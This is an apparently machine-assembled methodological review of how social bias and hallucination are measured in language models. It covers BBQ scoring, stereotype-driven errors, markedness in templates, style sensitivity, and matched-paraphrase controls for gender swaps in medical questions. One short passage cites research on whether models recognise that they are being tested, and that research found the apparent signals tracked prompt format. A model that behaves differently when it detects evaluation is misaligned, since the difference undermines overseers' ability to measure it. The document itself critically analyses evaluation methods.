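In an anti-stereotype story from the Bias Intervention Dataset, the most plausible wrong answer is the one that follows the stereotype. If a neighbour with PTSD calms someone else down and a model names her as the violent one, Zhang and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the story. But the answer is also an instance of model bias, so the finding that bias causes hallucination may partly mean that biased models give biased answers. BBQ, the test that supplied the scenarios, measures model bias directly, so comparing the two datasets shows how serious this objection is.

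### Ambiguous and disambiguated contexts

BBQ pairs each question with an *ambiguous* context, which lacks the answer, and a *disambiguated* context, which contains it. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, new members of a book club meet two organizers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is who was forgetful. This context is ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated context adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the correct answer contradicts the stereotype that old people are forgetful. Other versions swap the ages, so the correct answer agrees with the stereotype.

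A stereotyped answer fills a gap in the text when the context is ambiguous, but contradicts the text when the context is disambiguated. The stories in the Bias Intervention Dataset resemble disambiguated contexts because each story has one person as its correct answer.

Parrish and colleagues calculate *s*, the share of answers other than "unknown" that follow the stereotype. The bias score for disambiguated contexts is 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if these answers are evenly split and 1 if they all follow the stereotype. For ambiguous contexts, they multiply this by the error rate, giving (1 − accuracy) × (2*s* − 1), so a model that seldom names anyone gets a score near zero.

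"BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering" (2021) found that up to 77% of models' errors on ambiguous contexts followed the stereotype. The effect was weaker in disambiguated contexts, where models were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer matched a stereotype than when it conflicted with one.

### The accuracy gap under another name

Suppose a model answers 100 disambiguated questions whose correct answer agrees with a stereotype and 100 whose correct answer contradicts one. It gets 96 of the first set and 90 of the second right, and names the other person whenever it is wrong. It has then given 96 + 10 = 106 stereotyped answers out of 200, or 53%, so its bias score is 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, which matches the accuracy gap of 6 points. Zhang and colleagues would record error rates of 4% on pro-stereotype texts and 10% on anti-stereotype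 texts, and treat the 6-point difference as the effect of the bias state on hallucination.

Some later versions of BBQ define bias as this gap. To score bias, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) takes the number of correct answers in contexts supporting a stereotype, subtracts the number in contexts opposing one, and divides the result by the number of disambiguated contexts. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for India, uses the same subtraction but divides by the number of answers other than "unknown".

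The Bias Intervention Dataset adds bystanders and non-stereotype versions to BBQ's scenarios. But its comparison of pro- and anti-stereotype texts still measures how much more accurate a model is when the stereotype favours the right answer.

### Models that can answer "unknown"

Zhang and colleagues left out BBQ's "unknown" option, and recent results suggest that the omission matters a great deal. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On disambiguated questions, the error rate ranged from 7% to 29% depending on the model and prompt. In most of these errors the model answered "unknown", and only 0.4% to 4.4% followed the stereotype. Stereotyped errors therefore made up at most 1.3% of answers (4.4% of 29%). Errors on ambiguous questions were much rarer, at 0.2% to 2.3%, but usually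 between half and four fifths of them followed the stereotype.

When models can answer "cannot be determined", the accuracy gap can reverse. Claude Mythos 5.1 answered 89.9% of disambiguated questions correctly and had a bias score of −0.91%. Anthropic explains that the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when naming the correct person would confirm a stereotype. If all its errors were "cannot be determined" answers and Anthropic used BBQ's formula, the model was about 1.6 points less accurate on questions whose correct answer confirms a stereotype than on the others. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also had negative scores, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.77%.

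However, abstaining can conceal a preference that a forced choice would reveal. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a model called Jev almost always chose "unknown" in ambiguous contexts, so its bias score was low, but the probability it assigned to named people leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven categories. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) found that the score can also hide differences between models. On ambiguous questions about gender, one model named someone 8% of the time and followed the stereotype in 81% of those answers. Another named someone 13% of the time and did so in 59% of those answers. Their scores were almost the same, 0.05 and 0.02, because the first model's stronger preference affected fewer answers.

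Evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias depends on the same distinction. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. Reasoning raised its average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 26.1% to 84.3% and lowered its bias score from 13.1 to 6.6. Errors became much rarer, but if the score follows BBQ's formula, a larger share of them were stereotyped, about 71% with reasoning compared with 59% without.

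Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, concluded that reasoning improves accuracy without reducing bias, but their bias scores are hard to interpret. One reasoning model was 99% accurate on disambiguated questions about race but had a bias score of −0.88. If half the correct answers agree with a stereotype, as BBQ intends, a model that accurate must score within about 0.02 of zero. The other models had almost the same bias score on race, so the −0.88 probably comes from how the researchers labelled the answers.

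Wu, Nian and colleagues also removed every reasoning step that GPT-4o had rated as biased and gave the remaining steps to a second model. The second model's accuracy rose in all four comparisons, each using questions that the original reasoning model had got wrong. But a biased step often argues for the wrong answer, so deleting it removes a bad argument as well as a stereotype. Deleting the same number of unbiased steps would have been a useful control. The published version, *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), calls the link between biased steps and wrong answers a correlation.

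### The wrong neighbour and the bystanders

Zhang and colleagues divided errors into two types to find out which ones the bias state affects. In an *unfairness hallucination*, the model names the person whose attribute is the opposite of the correct person's, such as the neighbour with PTSD instead of the one with wavy hair. In a *common hallucination*, it names someone with no stated social attribute. The bias state had a significant effect on unfairness hallucinations in all seven models and no significant effect on common hallucinations in any of them. They conclude that social bias affects only unfairness hallucinations.

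This is the most informative result in the paper for deciding what the effect is, but it does not establish that common hallucinations are unaffected. A rare type of error can have a low significance score (UCS) even if the bias state affects it strongly. Suppose anti-stereotype texts raise unfairness hallucinations from 100 to 150 and common ones from 10 to 15. If no story produces the same type of error in both versions, UCS is 50² / 250 = 10 for unfairness hallucinations and 5² / 25 = 1 for common ones. Only the first exceeds the threshold of 3.84, although both types rose by half.

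Errors classed as common hallucinations may well be rare. In the coffee-table story, the options without a stated attribute are Person-C, who has a guitar, and Person-D, who does not appear in the story. Neither is a plausible answer to the question of who reacted violently. Zhang and colleagues plot the significance scores but do not give the number of errors of each type.

The number of options of each type also affects how to read the totals. Each question has one option that would be an unfairness hallucination and two that would be common hallucinations, so a model that chose among the wrong options at random would produce twice as many common hallucinations as unfairness ones. If a model produced 60 unfairness and 40 common hallucinations, it would have chosen the unfairness option three times as often as each common option, on average. This imbalance cannot by itself create a difference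 between pro- and anti-stereotype texts, since the options are the same in both.

Comparisons with non-stereotype texts are less reliable. Both neighbours have the same attribute in those texts, so Zhang and colleagues count every error as common, even when the model names the wrong neighbour. A model that named the wrong neighbour in 8% of stories regardless of the bias state would appear to have an unfairness rate of 8% on anti-stereotype texts and zero on non-stereotype texts. Only the comparison between pro- and anti-stereotype texts avoids this problem.

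That comparison also closely resembles BBQ's bias score. Naming the wrong neighbour follows the stereotype in an anti-stereotype story and goes against it in a pro-stereotype story. Subtracting the number of unfairness hallucinations in pro-stereotype stories from the number in anti-stereotype stories therefore gives the excess of stereotyped errors over counter-stereotyped ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' confidence in their answers. They define confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's *n* tokens, (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). Average confidence was highest for correct answers, slightly lower for unfairness hallucinations and lowest for common hallucinations. They infer that detectors based on these probabilities will have more trouble finding unfairness hallucinations than common ones.

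This is a reasonable practical warning, but stereotypes may not explain the high confidence. A neighbour who takes part in the incident is a more plausible answer than a bystander, whatever her attributes. Comparing stereotyped with counter-stereotyped choices of the wrong neighbour would separate the two explanations. The confidence formula may also make the gap between correct and wrong answers look small. If an answer such as "Person-B" consists of two nearly certain tokens followed by a letter with a probability of 50%, its confidence is about 79%.

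### Wrong answers and lucky ones

There is a good case that the effect on hallucination is real, because the evaluator sets the bias state before the model answers, and the model makes more errors on one version of the story than on the other. That is a causal effect even if it is limited to one type of error. The foreign names that Ladhak and colleagues inserted in biographies caused errors about nationality, which would still be errors if the rest of each summary were accurate. Similarly, if a hospital report describes a patient with PTSD restraining a violent patient, a summary that reverses their roles misrepresents the report, even if we call the mistake model bias.

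There is also a strong case for treating stereotyped misreading as a second measurement of model bias, because a model can produce the same pattern even if it ignores the relevant part of the story equally often in every version. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, whatever the bias state. In those cases, it names the neighbour suggested by the stereotype 80% of the time, but if both neighbours have the same attribute, it names each equally often.

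| Version | Lapses | Wrong answers among lapses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-stereotype | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Non-stereotype | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Pro-stereotype | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The error rates follow the same order as in all seven models, but the bias state doesn't affect how often the model ignores the story. When the model ignores the pro-stereotype version, it usually still gives the correct answer by luck. Pro-stereotype texts would then hide failures to follow the text rather than prevent them.

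The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Removing this model's preference for stereotyped answers would make the error rate 5% on every version. That would lower the rate on anti-stereotype texts, but the average over pro- and anti-stereotype texts would still be 5%. To make fewer errors in total, the model would have to lapse less often.

The published scores do not entirely fit a constant rate of lapses. If there are 1,000 pairs and no story is wrong in both versions, the rates in the table give a UCS of 30² / 130 = 6.9 for anti- against non-stereotype texts, and a magnitude of 30² / 70 = 12.9 for pro- against non-stereotype texts. The second figure is larger because the same squared difference is divided by fewer errors.

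Age shows this pattern, with median magnitudes of 11.4 and 28.6. In the other four categories, the median magnitudes of the scores are much larger for anti- against non-stereotype texts (21.6 to 94.3) than for pro- against non-stereotype texts (3.0 to 10.6). This suggests that contradicting a stereotype may increase the number of lapses as well as determine which ones produce errors. This evidence is tentative because the same asymmetry would appear if the non-stereotype stories were easier for some unrelated reason.

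### Questions about other details

An evaluator could test whether contradicting a stereotype makes a model less faithful in general by asking about details of the same story that are unrelated to the stereotype. After the coffee-table story, for example, the evaluator could ask who has a guitar or which piece of furniture was at risk. The answers are the same in every version, and the stereotype about PTSD does not favour any of them. Errors on these questions should also increase if anti-stereotype texts disrupt the model's use of the whole story, but not if the stereotype only provides a competing answer to the question about violence.

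Even if the test found no effect, the model could still be misreading only the sentence that conflicts with the stereotype. But a null result would rule out the broader claim that such texts make hallucinations in general more likely, provided that the test could detect a meaningful increase. The questions would have to be hard enough for the model to make some errors, which probably requires longer stories. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3% and 4% of pairs had one right and one wrong answer, an evaluator would need about 3,100 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

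*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports a similar control. It added mistakes typical of second-language learners to several tests, including WinoBias, in which a model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. At an error level of 30%, accuracy fell by 8.7 to 11.3 points on sentences that contradicted a gender stereotype and by 3.5 to 5.8 points on those that agreed with one. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions without demographic content, fell by 2.9 to 4.6 points.

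The paper attributes the additional loss to the stereotype, which offers an alternative answer. But the results would also fit if the language mistakes confused the models equally often on both kinds of WinoBias sentence. If the confused models then chose the stereotyped person two thirds of the time, the loss would be twice as large on the sentences that contradict the stereotype.

The other control, disambiguated BBQ questions, is less neutral than the paper suggests, because the correct answer contradicts a stereotype in half of them and agrees with one in the other half. MMLU is a better control for general comprehension, but its questions come from different texts. The result therefore doesn't show whether a story about a calm neighbour with PTSD also makes a model more likely to misread an unrelated detail, such as who owns the guitar.

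## Templates that match in content but sound unnatural

A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". An evaluator fills the gap with a different social group each time and keeps the other words the same, so the versions cannot differ in topic or events, but they can differ in how natural they sound. People seldom write "a white cartoonist", and a model may make more errors on that phrase because it is unusual, regardless of what it has learned about white people. The stories of Zhang and colleagues also come from templates, so the same could happen there with other groups.

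### Misjudged sentences about white people

*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) filled in three sets of templates with words for six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and white. Models then classified each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. Their errors are misclassifications rather than hallucinations, but a study of hallucination could use the same design.

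| Template set | Content | Sentences | About white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Remarks about a group's culture, heritage and so on, one third each negative, neutral and positive | 3,300 | 300 |
| NS-Prompts | Job descriptions from Wikipedia, all neutral | 48,840 | 4,440 |
| Regard | Short statements about a person, such as "was a pimp" | 5,555 | 505 |

Kohankhaki and colleagues trained eleven models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentiment, using 11,855 sentences from another dataset. For each of six groups, they calculated the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly labeled negative, then subtracted the six-group average to get that group's gap. If the rate were 12% for white people and 6% for each of the other groups, the average would be 7%, and the gap would be +5 points for white people and −1 point for each other group. They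 calculated a second gap in the same way for sentences wrongly labeled positive.

On the Amazon templates, most models wrongly called sentences about white people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly called them positive significantly less often. On the job descriptions, every model again wrongly called these sentences positive less often, but the increase in wrong negative labels appeared mainly in RoBERTa and Llama-2. The differences on Regard were similar but smaller. Many models showed much the same pattern for sentences about African Americans.

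Kohankhaki and colleagues show the gaps for individual groups only in charts, but they report the difference between the highest and lowest group for each model, averaged over the three template sets. The next table gives this difference for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Range, wrongly negative | Range, wrongly positive | Accuracy on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 20.7 points | 14.3 points | 64.7% |
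| RoBERTa 355M | 19.8 points | 15.4 points | 62.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.4 points | 13.3 points | 51.3% |
| OPT 6.7B | 8.1 points | 8.9 points | 73.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 points | 14.1 points | 74.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.0 points | 8.9 points | 82.2% |

White people were at one end of the range in 58% of cases for "negative" errors and in every case for "positive" ones. With six groups, any given group would be at one end about a third of the time by chance.

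Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that newer models may be less affected. Llama-3's results support this, but Mistral's range for "positive" errors is about as wide as Llama-2's. Llama-3 was also the most accurate model on the Amazon templates, which leaves less room for differences between groups.

The extra training did not create the pattern. When six models classified the Amazon sentences from a prompt alone, the gaps for white people and African Americans mostly kept the same signs, though the estimates were less precise.

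### Markedness

Kohankhaki and colleagues do not believe that the models are biased against white people. They attribute the result to *markedness*, the linguistic habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. The argument has four steps:

1. American writers tend to call a man a "CEO" and a woman a "female CEO". Similarly, they are more likely to mention that a president is Black than that a president is white.
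2. A model trained on such text learns from many sentences about white people, but few of them use the word "white".
3. A template has to name the group in every version. "A Black president" therefore resembles the training text more closely than "a white president" does.
4. Models are less reliable on text unlike their training data, so they may misjudge the second phrase more often.

The edit changes both the group and the familiarity of the wording, and the comparison measures their combined effect. This can hide a real bias as well as create a false one. Suppose a model wrongly calls 10% of ordinary sentences about Black people negative and 6% of those about white people. If the unusual phrase adds 5 points to the rate for white people, the template gives 10% for Black people and 11% for white people, and the model appears to treat white people worse.

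### Evidence for the explanation

Unusual wording could explain why models make more errors, but it less easily explains the direction of those errors. If "white" only made a sentence harder to classify, models should also have wrongly called more of these sentences positive, but they did so less often. Models may tend to classify unfamiliar text as negative, or the word itself may have negative associations. It could have gained them if writers mention that someone is white mainly when race is the subject, since many of those passages will concern discrimination or conflict.

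Such associations might also explain the similar results for African Americans, since passages about racial conflict often mention both groups. Markedness alone does not predict those results, because writers often state that someone is Black. The results could also reflect real bias against Black people, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations using these templates.

The effect extends to other unmarked groups. In a further test with the Amazon templates, sentences about heterosexual people and men showed the same pattern as those about white people, though the results for men were less often significant. Markedness predicts this pattern because writers seldom state that someone is heterosexual or male.

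There is much less evidence from more natural text. The job descriptions came from Wikipedia, but Kohankhaki and colleagues inserted a racial adjective into each one, so they never tested sentences that leave race unstated. They point to two earlier studies that identified groups from metadata, people's own descriptions or a classifier, and did not find the odd pattern. One examined hate-speech detection and the other chest X-rays. X-rays contain no phrases like "white president", so the pattern's absence there is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Both studies also differ from the template tests in task and model.

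An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), describes some closer comparisons. In one, text that did not specify ethnicity typically received much more positive sentiment scores, and the researchers suggested that it represented white people better than text using the word "white". In another, by Bai and colleagues (2022), models continued prompts that named an ethnic group, and the continuations for "Black" and "White" had the lowest average sentiment. These results show that the pattern is not limited to one set of templates, but not whether rarity or association causes it.

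Kohankhaki and colleagues propose testing each sentence with and without the adjective, for example "a CEO" and "a White CEO". This would show how much the adjective adds, but it wouldn't change the difference between groups, because the plain sentence is the same for every group. If a model wrongly calls 4% of the plain sentences negative, 10% of those with "Black" and 11% of those with "White", the adjectives add 6 and 7 points, and the difference between the groups is still 1 point. An evaluator could instead let the plain sentence stand for white people and compare 10% with 4%, but then only one of the two sentences mentions race, and the plain sentence represents a mixture of groups.

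Adding an equally unusual adjective with no racial meaning, such as "left-handed", would be more informative. If "left-handed cartoonist" also led to too many "negative" errors, unfamiliarity might be enough to explain the result. Kohankhaki and colleagues consider a stronger test, training a model from scratch on text that states race consistently and then repeating the templates, but they have not yet tried it because of the cost. Their results are good reason to distrust the measured bias against white people, but they acknowledge that markedness remains a hypothesis about its cause.

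### Changing the style and keeping the content

Wording can also alter a bias score when the groups stay the same. In *Unmasking Style Sensitivity*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on two existing bias tests, then repeated the tests with the sentences rewritten in other styles. The first, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one expressing a stereotype and one contradicting it, usually by naming a different group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. The second, WinoBias, measures how much more accurately a model interprets pronouns when the answer fits a gender stereotype.

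In their causal graph, content and style each have an arrow to text. They assume that a person can change the style without changing the content, so they intervene on style, hold the content fixed and attribute any change in the score to style.

For CrowS-Pairs, a language model rewrote the sentences to be more formal or more informal, and software selected versions close in meaning to the original. Three annotators compared these with the originals and judged, on average, that 95.3% of the informal versions and 92.5% of the formal ones had the same meaning. They rewrote any version that not all three had accepted. Zhao and colleagues also made smaller changes, such as ending a sentence with an exclamation mark or starting it with "Apparently", "It's worth noting that:" or "Want to hear something?". The table shows the effect of four changes on the CrowS-Pairs score, in percentage points.

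| Model | Original score | Informal | Formal | Exclamation mark | Opening question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.69% | −6.27 | −1.72 | −1.33 | +2.08 |
| Llama-2 7B | 65.38% | −6.87 | −3.09 | −0.13 | +2.66 |
| Llama-2 13B | 67.24% | −8.33 | −2.98 | −0.20 | +0.59 |
| OPT 2.7B | 65.45% | −7.99 | −6.33 | −0.46 | +2.81 |
| OPT 6.7B | 67.51% | −7.58 | −7.75 | −0.33 | +1.78 |
| OPT 13B | 68.32% | −5.87 | −5.95 | −0.10 | −0.77 |
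| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.09% | −6.94 | −3.25 | +0.70 | −0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.24% | −4.07 | −2.79 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that informal language lowers bias scores, but formal language also lowered them in all eight models. Scores fell by an average of 6.7 points for informal versions and 4.2 for formal ones, so much of the effect may come from rewriting the sentences in any style. For example, if a rewrite introduced small differences between the two sentences of a pair, these would add random variation and pull the score towards 50%. The annotators checked that the meaning had not changed, but the two sentences may still not have matched word for word.

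Scores for some kinds of bias changed much more. OPT 2.7B's score for stereotypes about physical appearance fell from 74.6% to 50.7% in the informal version and 47.0% in the formal one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that appearance, sexual orientation and religion are the most sensitive to style. However, the printed percentages imply that only 63 pairs concern appearance and 84 concern sexual orientation, compared with 516 for race. If a rewrite reversed a model's preference in 30% of pairs, equally often in each direction, chance alone would typically move the score by about 7 points with 63 pairs but only 2.4 points with 516. The smallest categories would often show the largest changes even if style affected every kind of bias equally.

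The results also do not clearly support the conclusion that larger models are more sensitive. The effect of informal language grew with size in Llama-2 but shrank in OPT, from 8.0 points in the smallest model to 5.9 in the largest.

The effect of a change also depended on the test. Adding "It's important to acknowledge that:" lowered OPT 13B's CrowS-Pairs score by half a point but widened its accuracy gap on the first of WinoBias's two tasks from 11.2 to 24.3 points. Mistral's gap on that task rose only from 11.3 to 12.0 points. The WinoBias result is better evidence that style matters, because putting the same words before a CrowS-Pairs stereotype also endorses the stereotype. "Apparently" has a similar problem, since it can express doubt.

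### When style becomes a confounder

In these experiments, both sentences in a pair receive the same change of style, so style affects the score, but the design does not favour either side of the comparison. Style becomes a confounder when biased and unbiased prompts come from different sources. For example, an evaluator might collect stereotyped prompts from an internet forum and neutral ones from an encyclopedia. The source then influences both whether a prompt contains a stereotype and how formally it is written.

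If informal prompts also cause more errors, style distorts the comparison just as topic did in the example with crime and sport. Zhao and colleagues did not measure hallucination, so their results do not show how large the distortion would be. But some effect is plausible, given the earlier finding that language learners' mistakes lower accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

A similar problem arose in research on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Test questions tend to have a standard format that everyday requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two set of prompts to partly separate purpose from format. The internal signals that researchers had interpreted as awareness of a test mostly followed the format. Researchers testing for hallucination could likewise write stereotyped and neutral prompts in both formal and informal styles,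 so that neither style is more common in one group.

### Control and naturalness

Templates let an evaluator control every word, but the results may not apply to prompts people actually write. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues tested 16 models on fill-in-the-blank questions from four template-based datasets and six datasets of naturally occurring text. The two approaches often ranked the models differently. This shows that the choice of text can matter, but the study did not test for social bias.

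A template may also look like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts with features typical of tests made models more likely to use the singular "they" and less likely to use "he". A model might therefore appear less biased on templates than it is in ordinary use, though unusual phrases could make it appear more biased.

Natural text avoids these problems but brings back differences in topic and style, such as those between news articles about men and women. Steen and Markert edited natural text using rules, and other researchers use a language model. Both methods keep much of the original wording but can still produce an unlikely phrase. Templates are well suited to testing whether a stereotype can cause an error, while natural prompts are needed to estimate how often it does so in practice. If templates and natural prompts give the same result, the evidence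 is stronger than from either alone, because their usual weaknesses differ.

### Checking how probable each version is

An evaluator can look for unnatural edits by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions of a text. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is a suitable measure, and Zhang and colleagues used it to measure the models' confidence in their answers. If one group's versions are consistently less probable, the evaluator can check whether the difference in errors persists among pairs with similar probabilities.

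An average can hide a single odd phrase. Suppose an edit makes one word 1,000 times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by half in a ten-token sentence but by only 3.4% in a 200-token story, although the phrase is just as odd. The evaluator should therefore also check the probabilities of the edited words and the words immediately after them.

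The CrowS-Pairs method would miss some of this oddness because it scores only the words that the two sentences share. This prevents a group's name from lowering the score just because the name is rare. But the score also leaves out how surprising "white" is before "cartoonist", which is central to the argument about markedness.

Two words can be equally probable in a sentence and still have different associations. For example, a model might assign "white" and "Black" the same probability but have learned one of them mainly from passages about conflict. Many commercial systems also do not reveal the probabilities they assign to the user's text, so the evaluator has to use another model, which may have learned from different text and assign low probabilities to different phrases.

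Matching on probability can also remove the effect under study. CrowS-Pairs treats a preference for the more stereotyped sentence as evidence of model bias, so discarding pairs with unequal probabilities may discard those in which the stereotype is strongest. When a text is less probable because it contradicts a stereotype, the lower probability is a mediator, part of how the bias state affects the answer. The evaluator should remove only the differences caused by clumsy phrasing that the edit introduced. A contradicted stereotype and a clumsy phrase can lower the probability by the same amount, so someone has to read the sentences to judge which is responsible.

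## Patient gender and the need for comparison edits of equal size

Even an edit that reads naturally can change a model's answer simply because it changes the text, and this can be mistaken for an effect of the patient's gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They left out questions in which the patient's gender was medically relevant and swapped all the gendered words in the rest. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the swap, and to 14.1% when they instead kept the patient's gender and paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about as many tokens.

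The difference of 0.8 percentage points is about seven questions, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a quarter of the time. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference of 1.4 points is significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.038), so gender probably did influence the larger model, but the difference is only about a fifth of the 7.4% measured after the gender swap.

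A model may change its answer from wrong to right, so a changed answer is not necessarily an error, let alone a hallucination. The experiment matters here because researchers who edit prompts to study hallucination face the same problem.

### One edit, several changes

A gender swap, like the word "white" in a template, changes the wording as well as the intended property. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a *compound treatment*, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that makes other changes along with the intended one. The evaluator also has to choose how to state gender. "A 40-year-old woman", "40F" and "Mary, 40" all describe a female patient, but a model may respond differently to each.

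Estimating "the effect of gender" from one wording assumes that the choice of wording makes no difference. Epidemiologists call this assumption *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months, some also use formula, and some feed breast milk from a bottle. A baby's weight at three months may depend on these details, so starting to breastfeed has no single effect on it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains more generally that if one label covers several versions of a treatment, the same person can have several potential outcomes under that label.

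Researchers can respond by defining the intervention so narrowly that only one version remains, such as replacing "male" with "female" in the opening sentence, but the result would interest few people. They can also express the change in many ways and check that the effect stays the same, or estimate an average effect across versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the last approach, testing whether an edit changes the output more than a harmless rewording does. They acknowledge that this measures the average effect of the particular wordings used, not the effect of gender itself.

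### Matching the size of the edit

The comparison is fair only if the harmless rewording is about as large as the edit under study. To show this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 medical texts at five levels, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and gave the paraphrases to Llama 3.1 8B. With heavier paraphrasing, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should come to a clinic. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed tests or other resources, because the model almost always answered yes.

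A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless beside a paraphrase that changes 40%, even if gender mattered. Similarly, a heavy rewrite would look influential beside a light paraphrase even if its content made no difference. The method avoids this by matching each edit separately:

1. Count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited text, and divide by the length of the original.
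2. Have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens. A program measures each attempt and reports the result back, for up to 50 attempts.
3. Accept a paraphrase within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If there is none, use the closest attempt that does not exceed the target.
4. Measure how much the model's output changes between the original and the edited text, and between the original and the paraphrase.
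5. Test whether the edit produces the larger change.

In one text, a patient described as "28F" asks about pain in her arms after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens, or 1.7%. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

Matching worked well for small edits. Of the 200 paraphrases made to match gender edits, 196 were within the tolerance. But when the edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within the tolerance. All the others changed too little, by an average of 27 percentage points. This shortfall would tend to exaggerate the effect of the heavy edits.

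Two edits of equal size can still differ in where they change the text. A gender swap often changes short words throughout a text, whereas each MedQA paraphrase changed a single sentence. If the position of the changes also affects the model, matching the token count is not enough. An evaluator could reduce this problem by making the harmless changes in the same sentences as the gendered words.

### Changed answers and changed probabilities

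The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which the model's answer changes after an edit. It is easy to understand but ignores any change in the model's probabilities that leaves the most likely answer the same. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares the probabilities of all the answer options. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the edit and *M* is their average, then

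JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the options. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model moves from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in another.

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer does not flip, but the JSD is 0.021. If another edit lowers it from 55% to 45%, the answer flips, although the JSD is only 0.007. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many prompts start with a probability near 50%.

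For each prompt, the researchers subtract the paraphrase's JSD from the edit's JSD and test whether the average difference is above zero. For the flip rate, which has one value for the whole dataset, they resample the prompts many times and recalculate the difference each time. In simulations that added effects of known size to real model outputs, the JSD test reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip-rate test usually missed them.

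They also ran two checks on real texts. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The 8B model changed 87% of its answers and the 70B model changed 96%, which was 84 and 96 points more than with the paraphrase. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. On the 8B model, the effect was not significantly larger than the paraphrase's on four of their five measures, and on the fifth the difference was barely significant at the 5% level.

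The positive control shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but not that it can detect an effect of a few points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a more informative check in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. They planted disparities of known sizes and confirmed that their estimates followed those sizes. None of their 36 planned comparisons between applicants' names was significant after correction, and the check makes this null result more credible.

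### Medical advice after changes of gender and style

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared how changes in wording affect models and clinicians. They used Llama 3 8B to edit 100 medical texts in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound uncertain, and adding "colourful" language such as exclamations. Four models and 36 medical students then answered the questions about managing at home, visiting a clinic and needing resources. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

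Their main evidence was *mutual information*, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the edited ones. It was higher for the medical students, which they took to mean that the students' decisions were more stable. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. If a model says yes to 99 of 100 texts and gives the same answers after the edit, its mutual information is 0.06, using natural logarithms. If clinicians say yes half the time and change 20% of their answers, equally often in each direction, theirs is 0.19. By this measure the clinicians seem more stable, even though only they changed any answers. The models in the study nearly always recommended resources and hardly ever recommended managing at home, so the comparison with clinicians was doubtful.

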